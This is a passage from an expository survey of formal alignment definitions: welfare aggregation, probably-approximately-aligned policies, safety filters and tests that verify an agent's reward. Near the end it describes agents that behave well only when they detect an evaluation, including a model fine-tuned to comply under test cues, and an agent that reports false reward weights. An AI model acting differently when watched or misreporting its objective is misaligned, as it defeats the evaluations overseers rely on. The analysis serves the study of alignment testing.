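Applying the rule to each state separately also affects the result. Suppose two people alternate between utilities of 1 and 9, so that one has 1 whenever the other has 9. The egalitarian welfare is 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 10, much worse than the 40 from the equal action. But the two people's own discounted totals are about 47.9 and 52.1, so both do better than the 40 each would get from the equal action. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), which studies how to train a model on feedback from several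 parties, estimates each party's expected value first and then aggregates across parties. Which order is right depends on what the utilities describe. Income can even out over time, but eating well one week doesn't make up for going hungry the next. Berdoz and Wattenhofer aggregate across people at each state first, which has the advantage of keeping welfare a sum of rewards, so the Bellman equations apply. Under the utilitarian rule, both orders give the same answer.

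### What the utilities have to mean

These calculations treat one person's 4 as comparable with another's. Suppose the first person reports on a scale three times as long, so that 1 and 4 become 3 and 12. The utilitarian averages become 6 for the unequal action and 8 for the equal one, which reverses the ranking although nobody's wishes have changed. The Nash rule still prefers the equal action, because tripling one person's numbers multiplies the welfare of both actions by $\sqrt{3}$. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists this *scale invariance* among the rule's advantages. The gap still grows from 10 to about 17.3, so ε would need adjusting.

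Adding a constant to one person's numbers has the opposite effect. If the first person's numbers rise by 10, to 11 and 14, the utilitarian averages still differ by 1 in favour of the unequal action. But the Nash welfare is now about 9.9 for the unequal action and 7.5 for the equal one, so the Nash ranking flips. Everyone must therefore use the same unit under the utilitarian rule and have a meaningful zero under the Nash rule. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) gives a version of the Nash rule that sets each party's zero at what they would get if bargaining failed, though someone must then specify what would happen in that case.

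Berdoz and Wattenhofer require a rule to handle any set of utilities, respect unanimous preferences, ignore irrelevant options and count everyone equally. They list the rules that meet these requirements under different assumptions about the utilities.

| What can be compared between people | Rules that remain |
|---|---|
| Nothing | None, by Arrow's impossibility theorem |
| Levels only | The minimum or the maximum |
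| Differences only | Utilitarian |
| Levels and differences | Utilitarian, the minimum or the maximum |
| Levels, differences and ratios | Every power mean |

The definition of alignment therefore depends on how far one person's satisfaction can be compared with another's, a question that Berdoz and Wattenhofer regard as philosophical and leave open.

They also assume that the population and its utilities stay the same over time, and that people can observe and evaluate entire states of society. The agent has to ask people for their utilities, and they may exaggerate. Under the utilitarian rule, the first person could claim that the equal action is worth 9 rather than 4. That action's average would rise to 6.5, and the agent would choose it. Berdoz and Wattenhofer mention that a rule might resist such tactics, but they don't require it.

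### What the probability ranges over

A policy is *δ-ε probably approximately aligned* if, for any given state $s$,

$$V^*(s) - V^\pi(s) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{with probability at least } 1-\delta.$$

With δ = 0 this is the epsilon-alignment criterion again, applied to the society's welfare.

δ accounts for randomness in the agent's own planning. The agent asks a random sample of people about a random sample of possible futures, and an unlucky sample can mislead it. δ is not the chance that things turn out badly, because $V^\pi$ already averages over the randomness in the transitions. It also does not measure doubt about the utilities, the aggregation rule or the model of the world, because the guarantee takes all of those as given.

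Suppose a planner for the machine draws its samples once and then fixes a policy. In 99 cases out of 100 the policy is exactly aligned, and in the remaining case it always takes the shortcut, with a gap of 8. This planner satisfies the definition with δ = 0.01, however small ε is, because the definition does not limit the loss in the remaining case.

If the planner instead draws new samples at each decision and goes wrong once in a hundred times, it behaves like the agent that takes the shortcut on 1% of its runs, which has a gap of 0.73. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's proofs cover planners of this kind in two ways. One is to require good estimates at each of the first $k$ decisions and to treat everything after that as lost, which costs little because $\gamma^k$ is small. The other is to count the sampling as part of the policy's own randomness. If each estimate of $Q^*$ is within $e$ of the truth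 except with probability $\eta$, the policy gap is at most

$$\frac{2e + 2\eta\,(V_{\max}-V_{\min})}{1-\gamma},$$

where $V_{\max}$ and $V_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest possible values. No probability is left over in this version, so it gives a guarantee with δ = 0.

The guarantee applies to each state separately, so with δ = 0.01, a policy for the machine's three states could have up to a 3% chance of failing in at least one of them.

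### When such a policy exists

The agent plans with an approximate model of the world, $\hat P$. Berdoz and Wattenhofer measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\ln(P/\hat P)$ over what really happens. It is zero for a perfect model. Their theorem assumes a finite set of actions and a finite $q$. For any ε > 0 and any δ from 0 up to but not including 1, a computable δ-ε aligned policy exists if, in every state and for every action,

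$$D_{KL}\big(P \,\|\, \hat P\big) < \frac{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^6}{8\,(U_{\max}-U_{\min})^2}.$$

The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ enters the proof three times. First, an error in the model distorts the estimated value of the future, which can be $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as large as a single reward. Second, this distortion recurs at every level of the look-ahead. Third, the agent acts on distorted estimates at every step. The power is six rather than three because a divergence of $d$ can shift probabilities by up to $\sqrt{d/2}$.

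In the two-person example, with utilities from 1 to 9 and $\gamma = 0.9$, a tolerance of ε = 10 requires a divergence below about 0.0000002. If an event has a probability of one half, the model's estimate can be off by at most about 0.0003. Estimating the probability that precisely from data would take about 2.6 million observations of a single action in a single state. With ε = 1, it would take 100 times as many. A model that assigns zero probability to something that can happen, however rarely, has an infinite divergence and always fails the condition. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a less accurate model might still produce a good policy, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee it.

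To prove that the policy exists, Berdoz and Wattenhofer construct it by adapting a planning method from Kearns et al. (2002). The agent uses the model to draw $C$ possible next states for each action in the current state, then repeats this from each new state to build a tree $H$ steps deep. To estimate the reward for each action in the tree, it draws $K$ possible next states and asks $n$ randomly chosen people, the assessors, for their utilities in each. It then works backwards through the tree, assuming it would take the best action at each state, and carries out the action with the highest estimated value at the root.

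The original sparse sampling method, from *A sparse sampling algorithm for near-optimal planning in large Markov decision processes*, has a running time that doesn't depend on the number of states. This is useful for a society, which has very many possible states because each one includes the situation of every person. *Near-Optimal Time and Sample Complexities for Solving Discounted Markov Decision Process* (2018) gives a method for finite processes that finds the optimal values to within ε from about $|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ samples. This is close to the fewest possible, but it grows in proportion to the number of states.

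The disadvantage of sparse sampling is that the computation it needs grows exponentially with the horizon. For the earlier two-person utilities, with two actions, ε = 10, δ = 0.01 and a perfect model, the theorem's settings require a depth of at least 62 steps and more than $10^{10}$ sampled states per action at each point, so the tree has more than $10^{600}$ branches. In a society of a million people, about 99.9% would have to be assessors, even under the utilitarian rule, which is the easiest to estimate. In the theorem, "computable" means only that the amount of computation doesn't depend on the number of states.

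Better algorithms may help with part of this. *Graph Sparse Sampling* (2026) gives a bound that grows only as the seventh power of the horizon, though it also includes the square of a problem-dependent factor. Berdoz and Wattenhofer expect that even with more efficient planning, building an accurate enough model would remain the harder problem. They conclude that such policies are unlikely to become a primary tool for social decisions.

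The theorem also leaves out the egalitarian rule, under which the worst-off person determines the society's welfare. If one person is much worse off than everyone else, a random sample of $n$ people from a society of $N$ misses that person with probability $1 - n/N$. A sample of 100,000 people out of a million would miss them nine times out of ten.

### Safe policies

Berdoz and Wattenhofer therefore propose a weaker requirement that doesn't mention the optimum for the current state. A policy is *δ-ω-safe* if, in any given state, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every action $a$ that it might take satisfies

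$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V^*(s') \ge \omega.$$

A safe action leaves a future welfare of at least ω achievable on average. Berdoz and Wattenhofer call a state *destructive* if even the best policy starting from it achieves a welfare below ω.

With ω = 5 for the machine, careful and quick runs are safe because the optimal value in W is 10, and the shortcut is unsafe because the optimal value in B is 0. As under the τ-constrained condition of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, "always quick" passes and the agent that takes the shortcut once in a hundred runs fails. An agent that idles in X forever also passes because repairing the machine remains possible at every step, so safety in this sense rules out lasting damage but doesn't require the agent to do anything useful.

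The condition doesn't rule out all lasting damage either, because it averages over random outcomes and applies to one action at a time. If parts wear out and a quick run breaks the machine one time in ten, the expected optimal value after a quick run is still $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. Each quick run therefore counts as safe, but an agent that always chooses quick will almost certainly break the machine within 100 steps.

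The method for enforcing safety works on any policy, including one built on a language model whose reasoning nobody can inspect. It uses the same look-ahead tree to estimate $Q^*(s,a)$ for each action and lets an action through only if

$$\hat Q(s,a) \ge \gamma\omega + U_{\max} + \alpha.$$

The immediate reward is at most $U_{\max}$, so an action with $Q^*(s,a) \ge \gamma\omega + U_{\max}$ must be safe. The margin α allows for errors in the model, the sampling and the limited depth. The policy then chooses among the verified actions in its original proportions. (The paper's formula divides their probabilities by one minus their sum. They add up to 1 only if we divide by the sum itself.)

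Unlike the existence theorem, this theorem places no limit on the model's error. A bad model makes α larger, so the filter rejects more actions. In the two-person example under the Nash rule, the equal action has a true value of 40. Suppose the tree estimates this value correctly, but somewhere the model gives a fair coin a 51.4% chance of heads. The margin is then about 22, and the filter rejects the action even for ω = 10, a level of welfare that every policy achieves. No other action passes either, so the policy stops. Even with a perfect model and everyone as an assessor, the tree would need on the order of $10^{90}$ branches before the theorem's margin was small enough for the equal action to pass at ω = 10.

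Berdoz and Wattenhofer's definition doesn't guarantee that when a policy stops because no action passes, the society is, with high probability, in a state that isn't destructive, although they say it does. For example, an action that breaks the machine with probability 0.4 and otherwise returns it to W is safe for ω = 5, because the expected optimal value afterwards is 6. If the machine breaks, the filter rejects every action in B, so the policy stops there.

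The margin must also be large enough for the model's actual error. As Berdoz and Wattenhofer acknowledge, nobody can measure that error exactly without knowing the true model, so in practice the guarantee depends on a cautious estimate of it.

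## Testing whether a policy is aligned

Berdoz and Wattenhofer's filter checks each action while the agent is running. Brown and colleagues ask whether a tester can settle the matter beforehand with a short exam, much as a driving test does for people. They call this problem *value alignment verification*. The tester picks a set of questions, $T$, and puts the same ones to every agent. The best test is the smallest $T$ that keeps two error rates within chosen limits:

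$$\text{gap above } \varepsilon \text{ in some state} \;\Rightarrow\; \Pr[\text{agent passes}] \le \delta_{\text{fpr}},$$
$$\text{gap at most } \varepsilon \text{ in every state} \;\Rightarrow\; \Pr[\text{agent fails}] \le \delta_{\text{fnr}}.$$

Both limits matter, because a test that fails everyone never passes a misaligned agent.

Testing whether a policy is aligned requires only a yes-or-no answer, so it should take less work than measuring the policy's value or identifying the agent's reward function, since many reward functions can produce the same behaviour.

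### Why watching actions can't establish exact alignment

Suppose the tester can only put the agent in a state and watch what it does. If the agent always does the same thing in the same state, one observation per state is enough. The machine needs only two observations, one in W and one in X, because no action in B can be wrong. Reading the agent's action probabilities would work just as well.

Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observations can establish exact alignment if the agent may randomise and the tester sees only its actions. An agent that takes the shortcut with probability $p$ avoids it $n$ times in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$, which is above zero whenever $p < 1$. With $p = 0.01$, the agent has a 37% chance of avoiding the shortcut in all 100 of 100 observations. A longer test would probably detect this agent, but it could still miss one with a smaller $p$.

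Approximate alignment is easier to check. If the agent's only mistake is the shortcut, its gap in W is $8p/(0.1+0.9p)$, which reaches 1 at $p \approx 0.014$. If a tester passes only agents that make 212 choices in W without taking the shortcut, an agent with a gap above 1 will pass less than 5% of the time. Keeping the same 5% limit for agents with a gap above ε = 0.008 takes about 30,000 choices.

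But this test often fails good agents. An agent with $p = 0.01$ has a gap of 0.73, which is within the tolerance of 1, but it fails 88% of the time. To keep both error rates low, the tester has to allow a few shortcuts and observe the agent for much longer. The tester would also have to repeat this in every other state.

### The test for a rational agent

Brown and colleagues assume that the agent is *rational*, meaning that there is some reward function $R'$ under which all its actions are optimal. The tester can then use a few answers about $R'$ to work out what the agent would do in states the tester hasn't asked about.

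They also assume that both reward functions are weighted sums of the same known features. Each state has a list of $k$ numbers, $\phi(s)$, that describe it, and

$$R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s), \qquad R'(s) = w' \cdot \phi(s).$$

The principal and the agent may differ only in their weights, $w$ and $w'$. Values are then weighted sums too. Define the *feature expectations* of an action as the expected discounted amount of each feature that follows from it:

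$$\Phi_\pi^{(s,a)} = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right], \qquad \text{so} \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = w \cdot \Phi_\pi^{(s,a)}.$$

The feature expectations don't depend on the weights. Once the tester has calculated them for a policy $\pi^*$ that is optimal under $R$, a single multiplication gives that policy's state-action values under any other weights.

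Now take an action $a$ that is optimal under $R$ and an action $b$ that isn't. With $\pi^*$ to follow, the agent's reward function puts $a$ above $b$ exactly when

$$w' \cdot \big(\Phi_{\pi^*}^{(s,a)} - \Phi_{\pi^*}^{(s,b)}\big) > 0.$$

Each such condition keeps one half of the space of possible weights, called a *half-space*. The weights that satisfy every condition form the *aligned reward polytope*. If the tester stacks the differences as the rows of a matrix $\Delta$, the test is to check that $\Delta w' > 0$ in every row. According to Brown and colleagues' theorem, an $R'$ that passes belongs to the aligned reward set, so the agent's gap is zero.

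The machine's rewards depend on actions, which the method also allows. The simplest choice of features is one for each row of the reward table, so that the weights are just the rewards. Only four features matter in W. If the agent takes one action there and then follows the optimal policy, the discounted amounts are:

| First action in W | Careful runs | Quick runs | Shortcuts | Steps in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
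| careful | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| quick | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| shortcut | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 |

Subtracting the quick and shortcut rows from the careful row gives

$$\Delta_W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 & 0 \\ 10 & 0 & -1 & -9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With the true rewards, $w = (1, 0.9, 2, 0)$, the product $\Delta_W w$ is $(0.1, 8)$, whose entries are the one-step gaps for quick and the shortcut. The proxy that gives a reward of 5 per step in B yields $(0.1, -37)$ and fails. A reward of 1 for every run, careful or quick, also fails, because the first entry is then 0, a tie.

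The tester calculates $\Delta$ once and can use it on any number of agents without computing each agent's best policy. Linear programming removes rows of $\Delta$ that follow from the others, which keeps the test short.

Ties in the principal's own preferences cause a problem that the theorem does not address. Brown and colleagues compare optimal actions with suboptimal ones but not with other optimal ones, and their proof assumes that $\pi^*$ is then optimal under $R'$. Suppose the principal values careful and quick runs equally, at 1 each, and a repair costs 14. Leaving a blocked machine alone is now best, because repairing it is worth only $-14 + 9 = -5$. Suppose also that an agent has the same rewards, except that it values a quick run at 2.

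If the tester uses the always-careful policy to calculate $\Delta$, this agent passes every row. But the agent will run the machine quickly forever, which is worth 20 to it, so it pays for the repair and leaves the principal with a gap of 5 in X. The tester can prevent this by picking one optimal policy and requiring its actions to be strictly better under $w'$ than all others, including the tied ones. Some aligned agents then fail the test. The original table has no ties in W or X, so the test is exact there.

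### What the tester can ask

To apply the test, the tester needs $w'$ or something equivalent. Brown and colleagues work out how many questions this takes with different kinds of access:

| What the agent can report | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| Its reward weights | 1 |
| Its reward in a chosen state | at most $k$ |
| Its optimal values | at most $k(d+1)$ |
| Which of two trajectories it prefers | grows with the logarithm of the precision wanted |

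Here $d$ is the largest number of states that can follow a single action. The Bellman equation converts values into rewards. If an agent reports a value of 10 for W and also 10 for a careful run there, its reward for the run is $10 - 0.9 \times 10 = 1$. Rewards in enough different states give a system of linear equations whose solution is $w'$. With six features and $d = 1$, the machine needs to ask for at most 12 values.

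A preference between two trajectories gives a half-space. Because the machine is deterministic, the tester can recover $\Delta_W$ exactly from the answers to two questions. The first is whether the agent prefers careful runs forever to one quick run followed by careful ones. The second is whether it prefers careful runs forever to a shortcut followed by staying in B forever. When outcomes are random, a single trajectory generally doesn't match the expected amounts, so the answers only approximate the polytope. Brown and colleagues rely on an earlier result that the region still consistent with the answers shrinks exponentially with the number of random comparisons.

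These counts assume honest answers. An agent that reports one set of weights and acts on another would pass with a single question.

### Choosing states when only actions are visible

When a tester can query an agent only for its actions, Brown and colleagues use heuristics to choose a few test states. The tester asks for one action in each state and fails the agent if any action is suboptimal under $R$.

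One heuristic looks for *critical states*, where the best action is much better than the average one:

$$Q^*(s,\pi^*(s)) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_a Q^*(s,a) > t.$$

For the machine, the left-hand side is 2.7 in W, 0.4 in X and 0 in B. The tester asks about both W and X when $t = 0.2$, but only about W when $t = 0.5$, in which case an agent that idles in X forever passes with a gap of 8. The right threshold depends on the scale of the rewards, and a large environment can have many critical states that are redundant as tests.

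Another heuristic uses machine teaching to find the smallest set of demonstrations that would teach a learner the reward function. The tester hides the actions in those demonstrations and asks the agent what it would do at each step. In the machine example, one demonstration starting in X covers everything because it shows a repair and then careful runs, though every step after the second repeats the second question.

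The third heuristic starts from the polytope. The tester calculates $\Delta$, removes the redundant rows, and asks for an action in each state that still has a row (here, W and X).

All three tests accept any optimal action, so they never fail an exactly aligned agent. They can pass a misaligned agent, since an agent that acts carefully in a single run in W may still take a shortcut later.

Brown and colleagues also describe a direct search for a test of approximate alignment, though they consider the search intractable except in the simplest environments. The test would flag an agent as soon as the agent takes an action with a one-step gap above ε, and they say that it never fails an epsilon-aligned agent. That is true for agents that don't randomise, but an agent that takes the shortcut once in a hundred runs is epsilon-aligned for ε = 1 and would still fail, because it eventually takes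 an action with a one-step gap of 8. The test also fails to flag "always quick" at ε = 0.5, because no single run loses that much.

### What happened in the experiments

Brown and colleagues first built tests for a small gridworld, an island surrounded by water. The principal's reward is 50 for the green goal, −1 for each white square and −50 for water. Two preference questions are enough to verify the alignment of any rational agent whose reward depends on these three types of square. The first checks that the agent prefers going to the goal over visiting more white squares, and the second that it prefers crossing white squares to entering water. The polytope heuristic also needed only two states. The machine-teaching test followed a path that began near the water and included several redundant squares, and the critical-state test was even longer.

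They then varied the size of the grid and the number of features. For each combination, they generated 50 random environments and 50 random reward functions, and used the optimal policy for each reward function as an agent to test. Accuracy here means the share of misaligned agents that the test detected.

| Test | Accuracy | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Reward weights | perfect | 1 question |
| Trajectory preferences | perfect | more than 1 |
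| Machine teaching | nearly perfect | shorter than critical states |
| Polytope heuristic | high, with some wrong passes | short, grows with the number of features |
| Critical states, $t = 0.2$ | depends heavily on $t$ | grows with the size of the grid |

The perfect scores agree with the theory but do not test it, because every agent was rational by construction and used the right features. For the same reason, the heuristics were never tested on an agent that usually acts well but occasionally makes a mistake, the kind that action tests are worst at detecting.

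The driving experiment is closer to practice because the tester doesn't have the principal's reward function. A person answers questions about which of two simulated drives they prefer, and an algorithm estimates their reward weights from the answers. The algorithm then builds the test from the same questions, dropping duplicates, questions where the drives' estimated values differ by less than ε, and questions whose answers follow from the others. An agent passes if it agrees with the person on every remaining question.

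With a simulated person, the best tests were 100% accurate, and one of them needed only six of the original 100 questions. Collecting more than 50 answers brought little improvement. However, Brown and colleagues counted an agent as truly aligned if it agreed with the simulated person on all the suitable questions from a pool of more than 1,000, so the result shows that six questions can predict the outcome of a much longer questionnaire. They didn't calculate a policy gap for these agents.

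A policy gap could well differ, because dropping close comparisons can hide a loss that builds up. At ε = 0.5, the machine's test omits the question about a single quick run, so an agent that always chooses quick can pass.

In a pilot with real human preferences, supplied by the researchers themselves, the best accuracy was 72%. They had aimed for a roughly equal mix of aligned and misaligned agents, so guessing would score about 50%. They labelled a reward function as aligned if a drive that was optimal under it looked reasonable. They admit that this procedure is unjustified because it doesn't examine situations that a reasonable driver rarely gets into, so some of the 28% of results counted as wrong may be due to errors in the labels.

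### Two questions for a whole family of environments

A test in one environment doesn't show what the agent would do in another. Brown and colleagues prove that two questions can be enough to test alignment in every environment with the same states and reward function. Learning the agent's reward function takes more questions. They cite Amin and Singh (2016), where the number of questions grows with the logarithm of the number of states.

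The proof uses the earlier bound for a nearly correct objective, which holds for any transitions. Once both reward functions are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the tester only has to establish that they differ by at most $e = \varepsilon(1-\gamma)/2$ in every state, which can be done with gambles.

Let $s_{\max}$ and $s_{\min}$ be the states with the highest and lowest reward under $R$. The tester builds two environments in which every other state $s$ offers a choice between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to $s_{\max}$ or $s_{\min}$. The agent then remains wherever the gamble takes it. In the first environment, the probability of reaching $s_{\max}$ is the rescaled reward of $s$ minus $e$, and in the second it is the rescaled reward plus $e$. The tester asks:

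1. In the first environment, does the agent stay put in every state?
2. In the second environment, does it gamble in every state?

If the agent stays when the odds are slightly too low and gambles when they are slightly too high, its own rescaled reward for $s$ must lie between the two probabilities. Two yes answers therefore mean that $R'$ is within $e$ of $R$ everywhere.

The count of two questions is a little misleading, because the answer to each question is a complete policy. With a million states, the tester has to learn two million choices. The tester also needs to know $R$ precisely in every state and to have complete control over which state each action leads to.

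The machine example shows how much control this requires. Its rewards can be assigned to states if each state records the last action. A careful run then has a rescaled reward of 2/3, and a tolerance of one careful run gives $e \approx 0.017$. In the first environment, the agent must choose between careful runs forever and a gamble with a 65% chance of earning the shortcut's reward at every step and a 35% chance of paying for a repair at every step. No real machine allows this gamble, because the machine breaks after the shortcut and needs no further repair once it is fixed, so neither can happen at every step. The tester would have to build a simulation that gives these rewards without their usual consequences, and the agent would have to pursue the same objective there.

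Brown and colleagues also don't state that the theorem's guarantee extends only to discount factors no higher than the one used in the test. They allow the discount factor to vary across environments, but $e$ depends on it, so an agent that passes with ε = 1 at $\gamma = 0.9$ could have a gap of up to 10 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

An agent that assigns the same reward to every state is another exception. It is indifferent between staying and gambling, so it may give both right answers by chance and then do anything in a real environment. The proof implicitly excludes this agent by dividing by the difference between its highest and lowest rewards, which is zero.

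Failing the test doesn't prove that an agent is misaligned. With ε = 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that overrates one ordinary state by 0.075 fails, even though its gap in any environment with that discount factor is at most 0.75, which is below ε.

### Which agents are rational in this sense

A program that computes the best policy for a written reward function, like the agents in the gridworlds, satisfies the rationality assumption by design. Today's language models normally don't satisfy it. Unless the operator excludes unlikely tokens, they sample each token from a distribution that gives every token some probability. A rational agent gives positive probability only to optimal actions, so a model that could write anything is rational only if its reward function ranks all possible outputs equally.

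Better training wouldn't necessarily change this. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, train language models with a common method that rewards good replies and penalises departures from the original model, with a weight β on the penalty. The policy that maximises this objective exactly is

$$\pi(o \mid p) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid p)\, e^{R(o)/\beta},$$

where $p$ is the prompt, $o$ the reply and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the original model. If a harmful reply is worth $5\beta$ less than a good one, perfect training makes it about 150 times less likely relative to the good one than it was before. The model will still write it now and then.

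An operator can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable option. The model is then rational for a reward function that assigns 1 to whatever the model does and 0 to everything else, but, as with the all-zero reward, the tester learns nothing from this.

Assuming that the agent's reward depends on a short list of shared features makes testing easier. If every row of the machine's table has its own feature, the tester can learn nothing about idling in X from the agent's answers about W. With fewer features than rows, answers about one state also give information about others, but the agent's real objective may depend on something missing from the list. Brown and colleagues call the shared features their biggest assumption, but reply that a neural network can learn very complex features, and that recent methods let a robot notice when its features can't explain what a person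 wants and ask about the missing one. This helps with features the agent lacks, but does less about features that influence the agent and that nobody thought to include.

### Bounding the gap without assuming rationality

The tester can drop the assumption about the agent if they can inspect the agent's policy. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2022) studies a robot that learns a task from a person's demonstrations and must decide when it has seen enough. The robot doesn't know the person's reward function, so it samples many candidates from a probability distribution based on the demonstrations. For each candidate, it divides the gap of its own policy by the gap of a policy that acts at random.

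Acting at random in W is worth 3.25, so on this scale "always quick" scores $1/6.75$, or about 15%. Taking the shortcut at once scores 119%, which is worse than acting at random.

The robot then takes a high percentile of these scores as its bound, with an allowance for the limited number of samples. For example, if it draws 59 reward functions, the largest score has a 95% chance of being above the true 95th percentile. If that score is below the chosen tolerance, the robot stops asking for demonstrations. In a gridworld with 25 squares and four features, the bounds came close to zero after five or six demonstrations and were correct in almost every environment.

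This is a bound on the policy gap averaged over starting states, unlike a questionnaire score. It still assumes that the person makes mistakes according to the Boltzmann formula and has a reward that is linear in known features. The robot must also calculate values under each candidate, which is feasible in a small gridworld but not for a deployed language model.

Bou and colleagues apply similar statistics to language models. Their work builds on *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), which extracted a single reward function from a trained model and found that many others fitted equally well. They compare replies from models with up to 8 billion parameters before and after training to avoid toxic language. From these pairs they infer a distribution over reward weights, and they check the result by retraining the original model on the inferred reward.

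With only the first fifth of the data, the retrained model learned to avoid toxic words by producing repetitive, broken text. With more data, it reduced toxicity about as much as a model trained on the real reward. On a second task, judging helpfulness, the inferred reward scored the trained model's reply higher in only about 73% of pairs.

This is useful evidence about what training rewarded, but it doesn't bound a policy gap. Bou and colleagues treat each reply of about 20 tokens as a single decision, so there is no continuation gap to measure. If the model's objective isn't linear in the chosen features, the distribution over weights can also become very narrow around a wrong answer.

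### Agents that can tell when they are being tested

All these tests assume that the agent behaves the same way during the test as afterwards. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, drops that assumption and proves that no finite set of behavioural tests can then distinguish an aligned agent from one that complies only when it detects a test.

Suppose a light comes on whenever an inspector is watching the machine, and an agent is careful when the light is on and takes the shortcut when it is off. If we include the light in the state, the agent has a gap of 8 in W when the light is off, so it fails the every-state criterion. But the inspector sees the agent only when the light is on, so watching for longer never exposes it, though it would eventually expose an agent that takes the shortcut at random.

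Santos-Grueiro shows that this is possible by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, to comply when the prompt explicitly indicates an evaluation and to behave differently when equivalent prompts lack that signal. Because Santos-Grueiro trained the model to do this, the experiment doesn't show how often such behaviour arises by itself. Despite the theorem, testers can improve their chances by making tests hard to tell apart from ordinary use. If the light fails to come on in 5% of inspections, 100 inspections will catch the agent more than 99% of the time. Testers can also examine information from inside the system as well as its behaviour, as Santos-Grueiro recommends.

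*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that checking a system against a formal specification quickly becomes computationally intractable as the problem grows, so a general procedure for certifying alignment in open-ended use is unlikely. Restricted cases can be manageable, according to the paper, and the polytope test is one such case.

### What a behavioural assessment says about the gap

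Assessments of deployed systems differ considerably from the polytope test. According to the survey *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2025), evaluators commonly give language-model agents sets of questions based on a framework of values. For agents that act as well as talk, they add simulated scenarios and tasks with ethical constraints. Developers can report the results in a *system card*, a document that describes a model and how they tested it.

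To convert the rate of bad behaviour in such scenarios into a value gap, an evaluator has to specify how much value each failure loses, how often the situation arises in use, and how well the best policy would have done.

Suppose an agent runs the machine through 1,000 test scenarios in W without taking the shortcut. We can then be 95% confident that its probability of taking the shortcut is below 0.3%. If the shortcut is its only possible fault, and it behaves the same way outside the test, its gap in W is at most about 0.23. If a breakdown also injures someone, so that the one-step gap is 1,000 instead of 8, the same test result only limits the gap to about 29. And if the evaluators count only breakdowns as failures, "always quick" also completes the test with no failures, although its gap is 1.

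## Alternatives to the optimum as the standard of comparison

The policy gap compares an agent with one that knows the environment and the intended objective completely. Real agents seldom know either completely, so an agent can have a large gap without choosing foolishly. It may be fairer or more useful to compare the agent with the best it could have done given its information, a trusted mentor, or what the principal would have done alone.

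### The best that the available information allows

Suppose an agent in W doesn't know whether its principal values a quick run at 0.9, as in the original table, or at 2. The two values are equally likely, and the agent never gets feedback. "Always quick" is worth 9 to the first principal and 20 to the second, an average of 14.5, while careful runs are worth 10 to either, so quick runs are the right choice. If the principal is the first one, the agent has a gap of 1, but no agent with the same information could have done better on average.

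The agent would do better if it could find out who it was working for. If the principal makes the first run herself and the agent copies her choice from then on, the gap is zero in both cases. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built this kind of learning into the definition of alignment. In their model, now often called an *assistance game*, a human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$. The parameter θ describes what the human wants. The human knows θ from the start, but the robot knows only how probable each value is. The standard is the pair of policies with the highest expected value:

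$$\max_{\pi^H,\,\pi^R}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)\Big].$$

The expectation is over θ as well as the transitions, so this is the best the two could do if they agreed on their policies before the human learned θ.

Under this standard, the human has a reason to teach. In one example, a human makes two office supplies, and the robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 each of paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot starts out treating every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Suppose θ is 0.49. An expert demonstration maximises the human's immediate reward, so she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot learns only that θ is below one half, acts on its average estimate of 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02, but a robot that understands the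 hint makes 50 of each, worth 50. The total rises from 46.92 to 51. With full information it would be 51.02, and the difference of 0.02 is the reward the human gives up to communicate through her actions.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person behaves as if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this behavior is not always part of the best pair of human and robot policies. In their simulated navigation task with 500 different reward functions, the robot lost significantly less value when the simulated human chose demonstrations that taught it more than when the human acted as if unobserved.

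A shortfall from the best pair may be the human's doing, so it is a doubtful measure of the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that nobody can program both parties to follow an agreed plan. The doctoral thesis *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a related setting where a robot helps a person who is still learning which option is best. If the person treats her actions purely as signals, the two can learn as fast as possible, but they can do arbitrarily badly if the robot decodes the signals differently. In the office example, a human who wants only staples makes two. A robot that reads this as a request for paperclips makes 90 useless ones, and the pair scores 2 out of a possible 92. If the human had used the same reversed code, making paperclips to request staples, they would have scored 90.

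The best pair is also hard to compute. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce the search to a planning problem for a single coordinator, who must specify a human action for every possible θ at each step. The number of such plans grows exponentially with the number of values θ can take. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes that exponential factor and allows for humans who aren't perfectly rational. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the planning is still too slow for a robot to do while helping someone.

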